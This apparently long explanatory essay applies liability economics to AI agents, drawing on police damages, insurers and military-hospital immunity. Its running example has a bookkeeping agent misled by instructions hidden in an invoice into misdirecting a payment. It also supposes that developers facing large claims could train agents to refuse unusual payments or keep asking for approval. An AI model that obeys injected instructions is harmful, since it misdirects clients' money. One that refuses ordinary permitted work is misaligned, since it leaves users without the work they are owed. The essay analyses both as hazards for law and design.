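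Schwartz concluded that payouts had no financial effect on at least 60 percent of the 62 largest agencies. The unaffected agencies employed more than two-thirds of the officers in the group. A police spokesman in Chicago told her that litigation costs did not force the department to cut overtime or equipment, but a former lawyer for the city recalled that higher police payouts had left less money for screening poor children for lead poisoning. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues had warned on theoretical grounds that when damages fail to change how employees behave, the cost can shrink some other public activity and leave the harmful one unchanged.

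Ten of the agencies, however, had less to spend on other things because of lawsuits. The Minnesota State Patrol, for example, postponed equipment purchases and left vacancies open. Seven of the ten were state agencies, which generally received a single budget and had to pay for lawsuits out of it.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons is at the other extreme. The Treasury's Judgment Fund paid for almost all the settlements that Pfander and colleagues studied. Many of the Bureau's case files did not contain the settlement agreement or the amount, so the Bureau may not know what its employees' misconduct has cost.

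### Do governments respond to money or to votes?

Even where an agency loses money, it may not behave as a company would. In *Making Government Pay*, Levinson (2000) argued that lawyers and economists had wrongly treated the state like a firm. A company that pays $1 million in damages has $1 million less in profit, so its owners want to prevent the next accident if prevention costs less than the damages. A government has no owners who take home its profit. Politicians respond to votes, so a payment influences them only as far as it loses them political support.

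Suppose a city of 500,000 people pays $2 million a year, or $4 per resident, to people injured by an aggressive style of policing. If most voters think the policing keeps them safe, and the injured are few or unpopular, the mayor may lose more votes by stopping it than by paying. Higher damages might change the mayor's mind, but a court has no way to work out how much higher they would need to be. Constitutional rights often protect people whom the majority doesn't much care about, so this problem is likely to be worst in the cases section 1983 was written for.

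Levinson also thought that compensation could encourage the conduct it was supposed to discourage. When a government takes land for a road, the owners are the most likely to organize against the road. Paying them well gives them less reason to fight, which makes the road politically easier to build.

Gilles (2001), in *In Defense of Making Government Pay*, replied that damages still deter police misconduct, partly because a lawsuit, besides moving money, assigns blame and brings out facts that senior officials and voters did not have. Gilles also saw little danger of deterring too much, because qualified immunity already excuses the less serious violations and the ideal number of remaining violations is zero. This assumes that officers can predict which conduct a court will hold them liable for. If they can't, they may also avoid conduct that is lawful and useful.

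Rosenthal (2007), in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability*, accepted that governments respond to politics and argued that damages work for that reason. Politicians cannot spend money paid to plaintiffs on things voters would thank them for, so they have a political reason to invest in preventing losses. As evidence, Rosenthal pointed out that legislatures keep passing statutes that give governments immunity, which they would have little reason to do if paying damages did not hurt politicians.

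The statutes show that politicians dislike paying, but not that they respond by making public services safer. Passing an immunity statute may well be a cheaper way to avoid paying. Rosenthal thought the case for government liability was weak for ordinary accidents, since voters can already punish a government for dangerous roads. He defended liability for constitutional violations because constitutional rights are not supposed to depend on what voters want.

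Schwartz's budget data partly support both Levinson and Rosenthal. In Chicago, the city absorbed the overruns, so the police had little financial reason to change and people who depended on other services bore some of the cost, much as Levinson would predict. But when the Illinois State Police asked legislators for money to pay a $40 million settlement over a wrongful conviction, it had to explain what it had changed to prevent another one. That pressure was political, as Rosenthal's theory suggests, and the agency would not have had to explain this if a central fund had paid.

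### What agencies did when they had to pay

There is much less evidence on whether agencies injure fewer people when payouts affect their budgets. Schwartz could not measure this, so she asked officials in six places where payouts affected the police budget about it. Officials at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department and the California Highway Patrol said the cost encouraged them to prevent future claims. The Highway Patrol reviewed claims for lessons and kept checking whether its training was still relevant. The Los Angeles official thought the arrangement influenced managers but not officers on the street.

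Officials from the state police in Minnesota, Illinois and Ohio said the arrangement made no difference, because they would train and supervise their officers carefully anyway. Albuquerque's risk manager valued the police department's contributions to a central fund mainly because they showed the department what its lawsuits cost, and said the city could do this in other ways. These are only six opinions, and they come from people with an obvious reason to describe their agencies favourably.

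It would be difficult to compare police agencies that pay their own damages directly with those that don't. The two groups also differ in crime rates, salaries and training, so a lower rate of injuries among the agencies that pay would not show that paying was the cause. Many agencies keep poor records on the use of force, and agencies that make it easy to complain will receive more complaints even if their officers behave better.

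Since 2000, police in Washington, D.C. have had to pay small settlements from their own budget. In explaining the law, the city said that a central fund gave agencies "little if any incentive" to manage risk. Any improvement in police conduct would be hard to attribute to the budget rule, because the federal Department of Justice was already investigating the police, who agreed a year later to reforms under a court-supervised settlement.

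Colorado's reform presents the same difficulty. Writing in the American magazine Reason, Schwartz predicted that indemnities and budget rules would keep weakening the effect of lawsuits even without qualified immunity, although removing it might put other kinds of pressure on governments. A simple comparison of Colorado before and after 2020 could not test this, because the same statute also required body cameras and restricted when officers may use force, and it passed during a pandemic and nationwide protests against the police. A more informative study would compare Colorado agencies that pay damages from their own budgets with agencies whose cities pay for them, and check whether the gap between them changed after the reform.

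The payment data also bear on proposals to improve the damages remedy against federal officers. Vladeck argues in *Damages as a Missing Deterrent* that these officers now face almost no prospect of losing a damages suit, and that a better remedy would be an easy way to make constitutional violations less frequent. It would certainly help victims, but if the Judgment Fund paid as it does now, neither the officer nor the agency would bear the expense. Any deterrence would have to come from publicity, the facts that lawsuits uncover, or the unpleasantness of being a defendant.

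### Insurers and small police forces

Most American cities and counties are small and buy liability insurance, which often covers assault, discrimination and punitive damages. This creates **moral hazard**, where people take less care to avoid a loss because someone else will pay for it. John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, studied how insurers deal with this problem. He summarized the research in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, and published the full study in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2017.

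Rappaport found that insurers act as private regulators of the police. An insurer that expects to pay for the next injury wants to prevent it, and it can compare claims from many towns, which a force with a dozen officers cannot do. Insurers offer training and model policies on the use of force, inspect police departments, and charge more to those with bad records. As a last resort, they can refuse to insure a town.

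Small towns have to take an insurer's threat to withdraw cover seriously, because a single large judgment could ruin them. Schwartz found that some insurers had demanded new police policies or the removal of particular officers, and that at least some towns complied. Others lost their insurance, including Maywood in California, Sorrento in Louisiana and Lincoln Heights in Ohio, which all closed their police forces and handed the work to the county or parish sheriff. Whether the premium had come out of the police budget or the town's made little difference, because the force could not continue without cover.

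This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than any available for the large cities, because the insurers asked for specific changes and got them. But Rappaport's research was qualitative. It describes what insurers do and why towns listen, and doesn't measure whether insured forces injure fewer people than they otherwise would. When a town closes its force, the effect on injuries depends on how the sheriff's deputies who take over behave.

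Insurers also care about claims, which don't always match the harm done. In a companion article, *An Insurance-Based Typology of Police Misconduct*, Rappaport suggests that insurers may manage police violence better in some respects than traditional regulators do, because unlawful force often leads quickly to large claims. But an unlawful search that embarrasses someone for ten minutes may never lead to a claim, and a wrongful conviction may come to light twenty years later, when a different insurer covers the town. Rappaport therefore presents insurance as an addition to public regulation, which could focus on misconduct that insurers have less reason to prevent.

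### Immunity and caution in military hospitals

The argument that liability makes people too cautious is easier to test on doctors than on police officers. Nobody can easily count the justified arrests that officers decided not to make. Doctors, however, may order scans and other procedures mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and hospitals record both the treatment and what happened to the patient. The test requires a comparison with similar patients who cannot sue, and such patients are hard to find.

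The American military's health system insures both active-duty personnel and their families. If careless treatment in a military hospital injures a soldier's wife, she can sue the United States. A soldier injured the same way cannot, because the Supreme Court held in 1950 that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover injuries connected with military service. In 2019 Congress let service members claim compensation from the military for malpractice, but they still cannot take the claim to court. Soldiers and their families can both sue over careless treatment in a civilian hospital.

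The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences in *Defensive Medicine*, which NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* summarizes. They compared the gap in treatment costs between soldiers and their families in military hospitals, where only the families can sue, with the gap in civilian hospitals, where everyone can. They needed the civilian comparison because soldiers tend to be younger and fitter and would probably cost less to treat anyway. If the gap is larger in military hospitals, the extra difference may be due to immunity.

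Patients with more serious conditions might still choose one kind of hospital over the other, so Frakes and Gruber looked at places where the military had closed a base hospital and patients had to move to civilian care. Soldiers gained the right to sue when they moved, while their families had it both before and after. If the cost of treating soldiers rose more than the cost of treating their families, the new risk of a lawsuit was a likely reason.

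They found that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. They called this evidence suggestive, but the design is much stronger than a comparison of agencies with different rules. It depends on the assumption that nothing else about the closures affected soldiers and their families differently. A study can also miss rare injuries, so the absence of a measured effect does not prove that immunity was harmless.

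The difference was probably not due to any risk to the doctors' own money. When a soldier's wife sues over treatment in a military hospital, the United States is the defendant and pays any damages. But a claim can lead to an investigation of the doctor's work, and a payment can lead to an entry in a national database that hospitals check before they hire. The finding therefore supports the argument, made by defenders of qualified immunity, that lawsuits can affect officials who will never pay. It is also evidence against the view that an indemnity removes all deterrence.

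Immunity in the military hospitals may have done little damage because doctors had other reasons to treat soldiers well, including professional training, military discipline and concern for their patients. The same doctors also treated families who could sue, and may have carried habits from one group to the other. Police officers with immunity may work under much weaker supervision, and they often regard the people they injure as opponents.

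Excessive caution also takes a different form in policing, where it may mean failing to stop someone dangerous rather than ordering another medical test, so the 5 percent figure cannot be applied to the police. The evidence Schwartz reviewed suggests that the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on what police officers do. None of the six officials she asked about budgets said that the cost of lawsuits had made their agencies hold back, though few officials would want to admit it.

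## What does economic theory say about dividing liability among several parties?

Economic models of accidents assume that a party takes care when doing so costs it less than being careless. This assumption fits companies better than it fits governments, although companies also care about their reputations.

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In the bookkeeping example, suppose a wrong payment would cost the client $10 million and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The expected harm is then $200,000 a year, and each party can reduce it.

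| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Cut in the yearly risk | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to ignore instructions hidden in invoices | $40,000 | 1 percentage point | $100,000 |
| Deployer | Have a person approve payments to new accounts | $20,000 | 0.5 points | $50,000 |
| User | Check the bank details before giving the agent the task | $5,000 | 0.1 points | $10,000 |

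All three precautions are worth taking. Together they cost $65,000 and lower the risk to 0.4 percent, which leaves $40,000 of expected harm. The total cost to society falls from $200,000 to $105,000. The figures are invented, on the assumption that the precautions don't overlap. If the approval step caught only errors that better training already prevents, paying for both would be a waste.

American negligence law has a similar test, named after Learned Hand, the judge who worried about timid officials. Under it, a defendant is negligent only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm (Herbosch, 2025, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*).

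### Strict liability and negligence

If only the developer can reduce the risk, strict liability and negligence lead it to take the same precaution. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so it spends $40,000 on training to save $100,000 in damages. Under negligence, it pays damages only if it skipped the training, so it again spends the $40,000 to avoid them.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of risky activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) gives the example of drivers who take due care but still sometimes hit a pedestrian. Under negligence, they owe nothing for these accidents, so they may drive on a whim even when the risk to pedestrians outweighs the pleasure. Strict liability makes them pay for the harm, so they drive only when the trip is worth the risk. Businesses that are strictly liable add the cost of accidents to their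 prices, so taxi fares rise, for example, and people take fewer rides.

The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose automating the payments saves the companies $90,000 a year before they pay for precautions, and manual bookkeeping carries no comparable risk. After spending $65,000 on precautions, the companies are $25,000 ahead. But the client still faces $40,000 of expected harm, so society is $15,000 worse off. Careful companies would still use the agent under negligence, because they would not be liable for that harm, but would give it up under strict liability.

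This assumes that the client doesn't react to the risk. A client who understood the risk would demand a discount of $40,000, and the firm would then give up the agent under a negligence rule too. Shavell found that negligence works well for customers who judge risks correctly, but not for customers who underestimate them or for strangers. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list to someone else's agent could not have asked for a discount.

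American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argued against requiring that the activity be uncommon. That requirement seems hard to defend, because a common activity can cause far more accidents than a rare one. If courts applied it to AI agents, the case for strict liability would weaken as agents spread and the total harm grew.

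Strict liability can also discourage activity too much. Herbosch notes that early AI products may have benefits their developers cannot charge for, such as the safer roads that better self-driving cars might eventually bring. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models the release of AI that attackers can misuse and finds that weaker liability can be justified when access to the AI brings greater benefits. A subsidy might be better, since it could reward those benefits without making accidents cheaper for the developer.

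### Dividing the loss into shares

Strict liability gives a single injurer the right incentive because it bears the whole loss. If several injurers divide the loss, each bears only part of it but still pays the full cost of its own precaution. A party that pays a share *s* of a loss *H* and can cut the probability of that loss by *d* at a cost *c* takes care only if *c* is less than *s* × *d* × *H*.

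Suppose a statute makes the developer pay 60 percent of every loss, the deployer 30 percent and the user 10 percent. Training the model costs the developer $40,000 and saves it $60,000 in expected damages, so the developer does the training. The approval step would cost the deployer $20,000 and save it only $15,000, so the deployer does nothing. The user also does nothing, because spending $5,000 would save only $1,000. The total cost is $140,000, which is $35,000 more than it needs to be.

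Different shares would help, but no set of shares gets all three to act. The developer will pay for training only if it bears more than 40 percent of the loss. The deployer also has to bear more than 40 percent before it will act, and the user more than 50 percent, so the shares would have to add up to more than 130 percent. An equal split between the developer and the deployer would get both to act and bring the total down to $110,000. But a legislature would have to know roughly what the precautions cost and achieve to choose that split. Many precautions, such as testing, can also be taken to a greater or lesser degree, and a company that bears only part of the loss will stop testing too early.

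*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to deployers who check the work of AI systems. Each deployer pays for its own checking, although some of the benefit goes to others through shared tools and safety knowledge. The smaller the share of the harm deployers bear, the less they check, and in the extreme case they don't check at all.

Courts may not choose shares with incentives in mind. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors assigned fault for accidents involving AI. For a leaked manuscript, three of them each assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI system. The AI system cannot pay, so someone else must absorb its share. If the deployer absorbs it all, its share rises to 55 percent. If jurors instead scale up the other shares proportionally, the user's rises to about 41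 percent and the victim's to about 12 percent. On a $10 million loss, that would add about $600,000 to the bill of a user who may be unable to pay it, and cut the victim's compensation by nearly $200,000.

### Making each careless party answer for the whole loss

A negligence rule can avoid the problem of dividing liability into shares, because a party that takes due care pays nothing. Suppose any careless party is liable to the client for the whole loss. If the developer has trained its model but the deployer has no approval step and the user doesn't check, the risk is 1 percent. The deployer then expects to pay about $100,000 a year, which it can avoid by spending $20,000 on an approval step.

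If both companies were careless, they might divide the damages through recourse. Each would still have a good reason to become careful, because doing so would remove its liability entirely.

The table compares this rule with the alternatives. It assumes that both companies can pay $10 million. The user has only $100,000 unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Who takes care | Yearly risk | Expected harm plus precautions |
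|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Nobody | 2% | $200,000 |
| The user alone is strictly liable | Nobody | 2% | $200,000 |
| The deployer alone is strictly liable | Deployer | 1.5% | $170,000 |
| The developer alone is strictly liable | Developer | 1% | $140,000 |
| Strict shares of 60/30/10 | Developer | 1% | $140,000 |
| Any careless party answers for the whole loss | Developer and deployer | 0.5% | $110,000 |
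| The same rule, with a user who can pay $10 million | All three | 0.4% | $105,000 |

These results depend on the assumptions that clients notice every loss and sue, lawsuits cost nothing, everyone knows the figures, and no party pays another to take care. They also depend on courts being able to observe what each party did and knowing which precautions were worth taking.

Even when everyone is careful, $40,000 of expected harm remains, and under negligence the client bears it. A mixed rule could shift that cost to the deployer without weakening the incentives to be careful. It could make the deployer strictly liable to the client, with full recourse against a careless developer or user. The developer and user would still want to be careful, and the deployer would include the remaining risk in its prices. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy,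 2025) compares mixed rules of this kind with pure strict liability and pure negligence.

### The cheapest cost avoider

A simpler approach is to make whichever party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost pay for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the **cheapest cost avoider**. Herbosch argues that it is generally the developer, which controls an AI system's training and safeguards and can spread the cost through its prices. But users should be liable when they understand a tool's limits and ignore them, as when a doctor relies on a chatbot's diagnosis instead of medical judgment.

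Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also favours greater liability for developers, because operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and developers know more that operators don't. For financial AI, Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks either the developer or the adviser may be the cheapest cost avoider when the system carries out a task badly. This applies to the bookkeeping case but doesn't settle which company should pay.

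The idea works best when a single precaution would be enough. In the bookkeeping example, the developer and the deployer each prevent $2.50 of expected harm for every dollar they spend on precautions, and the user prevents $2. Making the developer pay for all the harm would be better than making the deployer pay for all of it, but the deployer and the user would then not take their own worthwhile precautions unless the developer could persuade or pay them to.

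### What courts can observe

If the client can prove the deployer's carelessness in only one case out of ten, the deployer's expected damages fall from $100,000 to $10,000. The approval step then costs the deployer more than it saves. Strict liability avoids this problem, so the choice between the two rules depends partly on the evidence an accident leaves.

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models liability for an AI system that acts as a doctor. A patient may get worse because the system made an error, because the patient ignored its advice, or because the disease progressed. Liability for the AI's faults can produce ideal incentives if the records separate these causes, but a different rule may be better if they don't. Chan also warns that developers can design the records their own liability will depend on. A company that expects to face a negligence rule may therefore have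 a reason to keep poor logs.

Courts can also require too much care. Suppose a judge thinks reasonable care requires a $70,000 approval system that prevents no more harm than the $20,000 one. The deployer will buy it to avoid $100,000 in expected damages, even though the system prevents only $50,000 of harm.

This happens because the simple rule makes a careless party pay even for accidents that its precaution would not have prevented. With a trained model and a careless user, the approval step would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so half of the accidents would have happened anyway. Courts normally require proof that carelessness caused the loss, but it may be impossible to tell whether the approval step would have prevented a particular accident. Herbosch suggests a method from medical malpractice law, where courts sometimes multiply the damages by the probability that the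 doctor's mistake caused the harm. If the deployer paid half of each loss, its expected damages would be $50,000, equal to the expected harm that the approval step prevents. It would then buy the $20,000 system but not the $70,000 one.

### When it doesn't matter who pays

The calculations so far leave out contracts. If the developer and the bookkeeping firm can bargain freely, which of them is legally liable may affect only prices. This argument applies the economist Ronald Coase's work on bargaining.

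Suppose the firm alone is strictly liable. Better training would save it $100,000 a year and cost the developer $40,000, so the firm could pay $70,000 a year more for a better-trained model, and both would gain. If the developer alone is liable, it could offer a $30,000 discount to firms with an approval step. The step costs the firm $20,000 and saves the developer $50,000, so both gain. Under either rule, the developer trains the model better and the firm checks new accounts.

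Tsoy (2026) gets a similar result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a mathematical model of one developer that supplies several competing firms. The developer and the firms can all spend money on safety training, and each firm bargains with the developer over the price of access. In the main model, only the firms pay for accidents. If a regulator moves some of that cost to the developer, the price of access rises enough to compensate the developer, and spending on safety stays the same.

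Adding new liability is different from dividing existing liability. In Tsoy's model, new liability makes safety spending more valuable, but it also makes the product less profitable, which reduces the sales that safety spending protects. The first effect is stronger when more training can prevent most accidents. The model covers frequent, smaller errors, not catastrophes.

The result that it doesn't matter who pays holds only under demanding conditions, including that each side can check what the other did. Tsoy assumes that the developer and each firm bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the price. If the bookkeeping firm cannot tell whether a model has had the extra training, it won't pay more for it, and the developer has no reason to provide it. Shavell described the same problem in restaurants. If diners know the average rate of food poisoning but not which restaurants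 are clean, a careful restaurant cannot charge more than a dirty one. The lack of public safety information about most AI agents suggests that many firms also can't tell which agents are safer.

Bargaining can fail even when neither side has private information. In the main version of Tsoy's model, the developer pays for training first and negotiates the price afterwards. If it expects to receive only 30 percent of the firm's $100,000 saving, it will earn $30,000 from training that costs $40,000. The developer and the firm would be better off if they paid for the training jointly, but separate negotiations don't lead them to do so. The number of customers also matters, because the same training protects every firm that uses the AI model. With ten similar firms, the developer would earn $300,000 from the same $40,000 of training.

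Buyers must also understand the risk. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a person who makes decisions with an algorithm's advice. In this model, making users fully liable is best if they judge the algorithm's accuracy correctly. If they trust it too much, its maker can profit from their mistake, and giving the maker a larger share of the liability can improve both the product and the users' judgment.

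Finally, a contract between the developer and the firm protects a stranger only if one of them is liable to that stranger. If nobody has to pay for the gym customer's lost place, neither the developer nor the agent's user gains by preventing the next such loss. The law has to make someone in the chain liable for harm to strangers before the parties can shift that cost by contract.

### Liable parties that cannot pay

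A party cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person would lose only $30,000 in an accident, so they have too little incentive to prevent it. Such a party may also start activities that are not worth their risk. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company stands to lose only $100 million.

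The employee in the bookkeeping case has $100,000. Even if the employee were liable for every accident and nobody else took care, the expected payment would be only 2 percent of $100,000, or $2,000 a year. Checking the bank details costs $5,000, so the employee never does it under any of these rules.

Shavell showed that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the two companies are careful and the user must decide whether to check. Under strict liability, checking lowers the user's risk of paying by only 0.1 percentage points, so the user needs $5 million in assets before checking is worthwhile. Under a negligence rule that makes a careless party liable for the whole loss, checking removes a 0.5 percent risk of paying, so $1 million is enough.

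By the same calculation, small deployers may take too little care. A careless bookkeeping firm faces a 1 percent risk of liability, so the $20,000 approval step is worth its cost only if the firm has at least $2 million to lose. A firm with $1 million would skip the step even under the rule that performed best in the table. Insolvency also undermines bargaining, because such a firm would have little reason to pay the developer for a safer model.

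Some evidence supports this theory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability found a strong judgment-proof effect. But it adds that a company that would lose everything in an accident may regard spending on safety as cheap, because the money would otherwise go to the victims. In theory, such a company could even spend too much. This effect is unlikely to apply to the employee, who would have to give up time rather than money.

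Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements and direct safety regulation. Another remedy is to extend liability to a party that has money and can influence the one that doesn't.

### Employers and firms that monitor themselves

Vicarious liability is the most familiar example. Lewis Kornhauser and Alan Sykes analysed it in the early 1980s with the same tools. If employees could pay for the harm they caused and could bargain freely with their employers, it would make little difference which of them the victim sued, because an employee who faced the liability would demand higher wages. But employees usually cannot pay, and making the employer liable restores the incentive to take care if the employer can see how carefully they work.

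In the bookkeeping case, the firm would be liable if an employee failed to check the bank details. With the other precautions in place, that failure exposes the firm to a 0.5 percent annual risk of paying $10 million, an expected cost of $50,000 a year. The firm would therefore spend $5,000 to make sure the employee checks, and the total cost would fall to the ideal $105,000. If the firm could not tell whether employees had checked, vicarious liability would do less to encourage care, but it would still make the firm's prices reflect the risk.

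However, strict liability can discourage an employer from looking for mistakes, a problem that Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman analysed in their 1997 work on corporate misconduct. Monitoring prevents some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers wrongdoing that nobody else would have noticed, and the firm must pay for it.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent makes 100 wrong payments a year, each of $1,000, and clients notice only 20 of them, so the firm pays $20,000. If the firm reviewed the agent's logs and reported what it found, it might prevent 30 of the errors but have to repay the other 70, which would cost $70,000. A firm that cared only about money would not review the logs. Higher damages for every error would discourage review further, because the firm would also pay more for each error it found.

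Arlen and Kraakman proposed treating firms more leniently if they monitor and report. In this example, firms could repay all the errors they find, while a firm that failed to review its logs would also face a penalty. On average, that penalty would have to exceed $50,000 plus the cost of the review. Someone outside the firm would have to check whether it monitors its agents.

Ramakrishnan (2026) makes the related argument that society depends on the developers of the most advanced models to discover and understand the risks of their own products. Liability after harm occurs is therefore "in certain respects perverse" if nothing else makes them investigate. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must check that developers investigate these risks.

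### Makers, users and injured strangers

A manufacturer's relationship with its customers is different, because a manufacturer usually cannot supervise how people use its product or dismiss those who use it badly. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked who should pay when someone using a product, such as a gun or a lawnmower, injures a third person.

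Hay and Spier found that users alone should be liable if they can pay for the harm. Users would then be careful, buy the product only when it was worth the risk, and pay extra for safety features that reduced their expected damages. Manufacturers would have to offer those features to compete. The result depends on buyers being able to tell how safe a product is before they buy it.

When users cannot pay in full, Hay and Spier recommended making them pay what they can and having the manufacturer cover the rest. If a user with $100,000 caused a $10 million loss, the manufacturer would owe $9.9 million. Users would still take too little care, but manufacturers would design safer products, and their prices would reflect the harm.

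This rule can leave society much worse off when users differ in how much harm they cause. Hay and Spier imagined a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, and one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. No buyer can pay damages, and the manufacturer cannot tell which buyer is dangerous. If the manufacturer is not liable, everyone buys at $10, and the total benefit after subtracting the harm is about $296. If the manufacturer is liable, it must charge $13 to cover production and the average harm of $3. The 99 safe buyers won't pay that, so only the dangerous buyer remains, the price rises to $310, and the total benefit falls to one cent.

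A liable AI developer could face the same problem if it charged every deployer the same price. Bookkeepers who use an agent only to draft reports might stop using it because they would be paying for harm caused by others who let it send money unchecked. The example is deliberately extreme, and the problem would be smaller if the developer could charge more for risky uses or restrict them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can do some of this, so it has more control over how its product is used than a lawnmower maker does.

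Hay and Spier also left open how far liability should extend along a supply chain. The bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 was made of fertilizer and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck. Each supplier made the attack possible, but it is far from obvious what precaution any of them should have taken. Hay and Spier's model has one manufacturer and one group of buyers, whereas an AI agent often has several suppliers.

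## How well does the comparison between states and AI companies hold?

A police officer works for an agency that belongs to a city or state. The bookkeeping firm and the company that trained its model have different owners and may be connected only by a contract, so it isn't obvious which of them corresponds to the state. The state has at least three plausible counterparts.

| Match | What it gets right | Where it fails |
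|---|---|---|
| The agent is the official, the deployer is the agency and the developer is the state | The agent takes the harmful step, the deployer gives it powers, and the developer shaped its behaviour beforehand | The agent has nothing to lose, and the developer neither owns nor funds the deployer |
| The user is the official, the deployer is the agency and the developer is the state | The user is a person who can take care and may fear losing money or a job | The user may never have seen the harmful step, let alone chosen it |
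| The agent or user is the official, the deployer is the agency and an insurer is the state | The insurer can pay, and spreads the cost over its customers as a treasury spreads it over taxpayers | The insurer cannot retrain the model or change the agent's permissions, and can only press others to do so |

Who most resembles the official depends on the accident. The agent does if hidden text in an invoice misled it, but the employee does if the mistake was attaching an old invoice. A legislature that based its whole scheme on one of these comparisons would assign liability wrongly in the other accidents.

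Comparing the developer to the state also hides a difference in whose money is at stake. The same taxpayers bear the cost of a police lawsuit whether the city pays from general funds or from the police budget. But when a court moves a loss from the bookkeeping firm to the developer, the developer's owners pay instead of the firm's. Companies therefore have more reason than public bodies to fight over their shares of a loss and to prevent losses they expect to bear.

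### What changes when software does the work

Courts and legislatures protect officials from lawsuits partly because they think the fear of being sued makes officials timid. An AI agent has no house or salary to lose, so this is no reason to shield the agent itself. But its developer might earn a few cents from each successful payment and face a $10 million claim over a bad one, so it could train the model to refuse unusual payments or constantly ask for approval. A developer whose agent does this too often will lose customers to rivals, a pressure that a police force doesn't face when its officers hold back. The argument from timidity is therefore weaker for AI companies, though it still has some force for the employee who gives the agent its task.

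Companies also respond to profit more directly than governments do, so Levinson's objection that politicians respond to votes rather than payments mostly doesn't apply to them. A developer has no city council to cover its overspending on lawsuits, but it may have an insurer, or investors willing to absorb losses while it grows.

The largest difference is that one model can repeat an error across thousands of firms. A human bookkeeper who makes 5,000 payments a year and misdirects one in 10,000 causes one error every two years. A model with the same error rate that handles 50 million payments a year for thousands of firms causes 5,000 errors a year. Each firm might see one or two and put them down to bad luck. The developer is better placed to notice the pattern if firms report their errors to it, and making it pay part of the cost of each error would give it a reason to look.

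Repetition also makes faults easier to correct. A state that wants 10,000 officers to use less force has to write a rule, train them in it and supervise them, and some will ignore it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can retrain the model once and replace it for every customer. Investigators can also give a stored copy of the model the same invoice a thousand times and count how often it follows the instruction hidden in it, whereas they cannot rerun an arrest. But retraining may leave some of the fault in place or introduce another, and a developer that has published its model for others to run on their own computers cannot recall the copies.

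### Giving the agent legal duties of its own

At present an AI agent cannot break the law, because the law places its duties on persons. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents directly. It also proposes requiring companies, at least in high-stakes uses such as government, to design agents that refuse to act illegally, even when the people they work for want them to. The paper mainly concerns future agents that match human experts at any task on a computer.

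The proposal responds to the danger that an AI agent designed only to be loyal might carry out an unlawful order that a human official might refuse, out of conscience or fear of the consequences. Liability rules for officials never had to address this danger. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a government staffed largely by such agents would be far more prone to tyranny. Damages are a weak safeguard here because immunity often protects both the officials and the state. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter article by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), calls for governments to verify that agents will obey the law before entrusting them with public power.

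The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares two ways to make sense of the claim that an AI agent broke the law. A legislature could make the agent a "legal actor" with real duties but no rights. Or courts could use a fiction and ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The fiction is easier to adopt because it needs no new kind of legal entity. But the essay argues for real duties, because agents may soon do things no human can, such as delegating work to copies of themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a judge would then have to imagine a human doing them. The fiction also cannot handle a law written only for AI agents, because no human could violate it.

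In the bookkeeping case, the firm is not vicariously liable for a mistake that the agent alone made. If the agent had a real duty of its own to take care, the client could make the firm pay by showing that the agent breached that duty, even if the firm's own procedures were sound.

But the client could get this result without such a large change in the law. A human bookkeeper who paid a new account because of an unchecked email would probably be negligent, so the fiction would work here too, as the Institute's essay accepts. A statute could also make deployers liable for misdirected payments. Legal duties for agents seem more useful as a design standard, and in government work where a damages claim is likely to fail.

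A victim who won a judgment against an AI agent alone would collect nothing, because an agent with duties and no rights cannot own anything. If a court ordered the agent's operator to retrain it or shut it down, a company would bear the cost. German law places the duty on the official but makes the state pay. A legislature that placed duties on AI agents without making anyone else pay could leave victims worse off than they are now, because companies could avoid paying by blaming the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this mistake by presenting their proposal as a complement to the liability of developers, deployers and users.

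The German rule has a gap of its own when an official relies on AI. In *state liability and risk management in automation*, the Würzburg Centre for Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence (SOCAI) is examining whether an unforeseen error by such a tool might release the administrator from liability. If the official had good reason to trust the tool, section 839 might leave the victim with no claim against anyone, because the state takes over only the official's liability.

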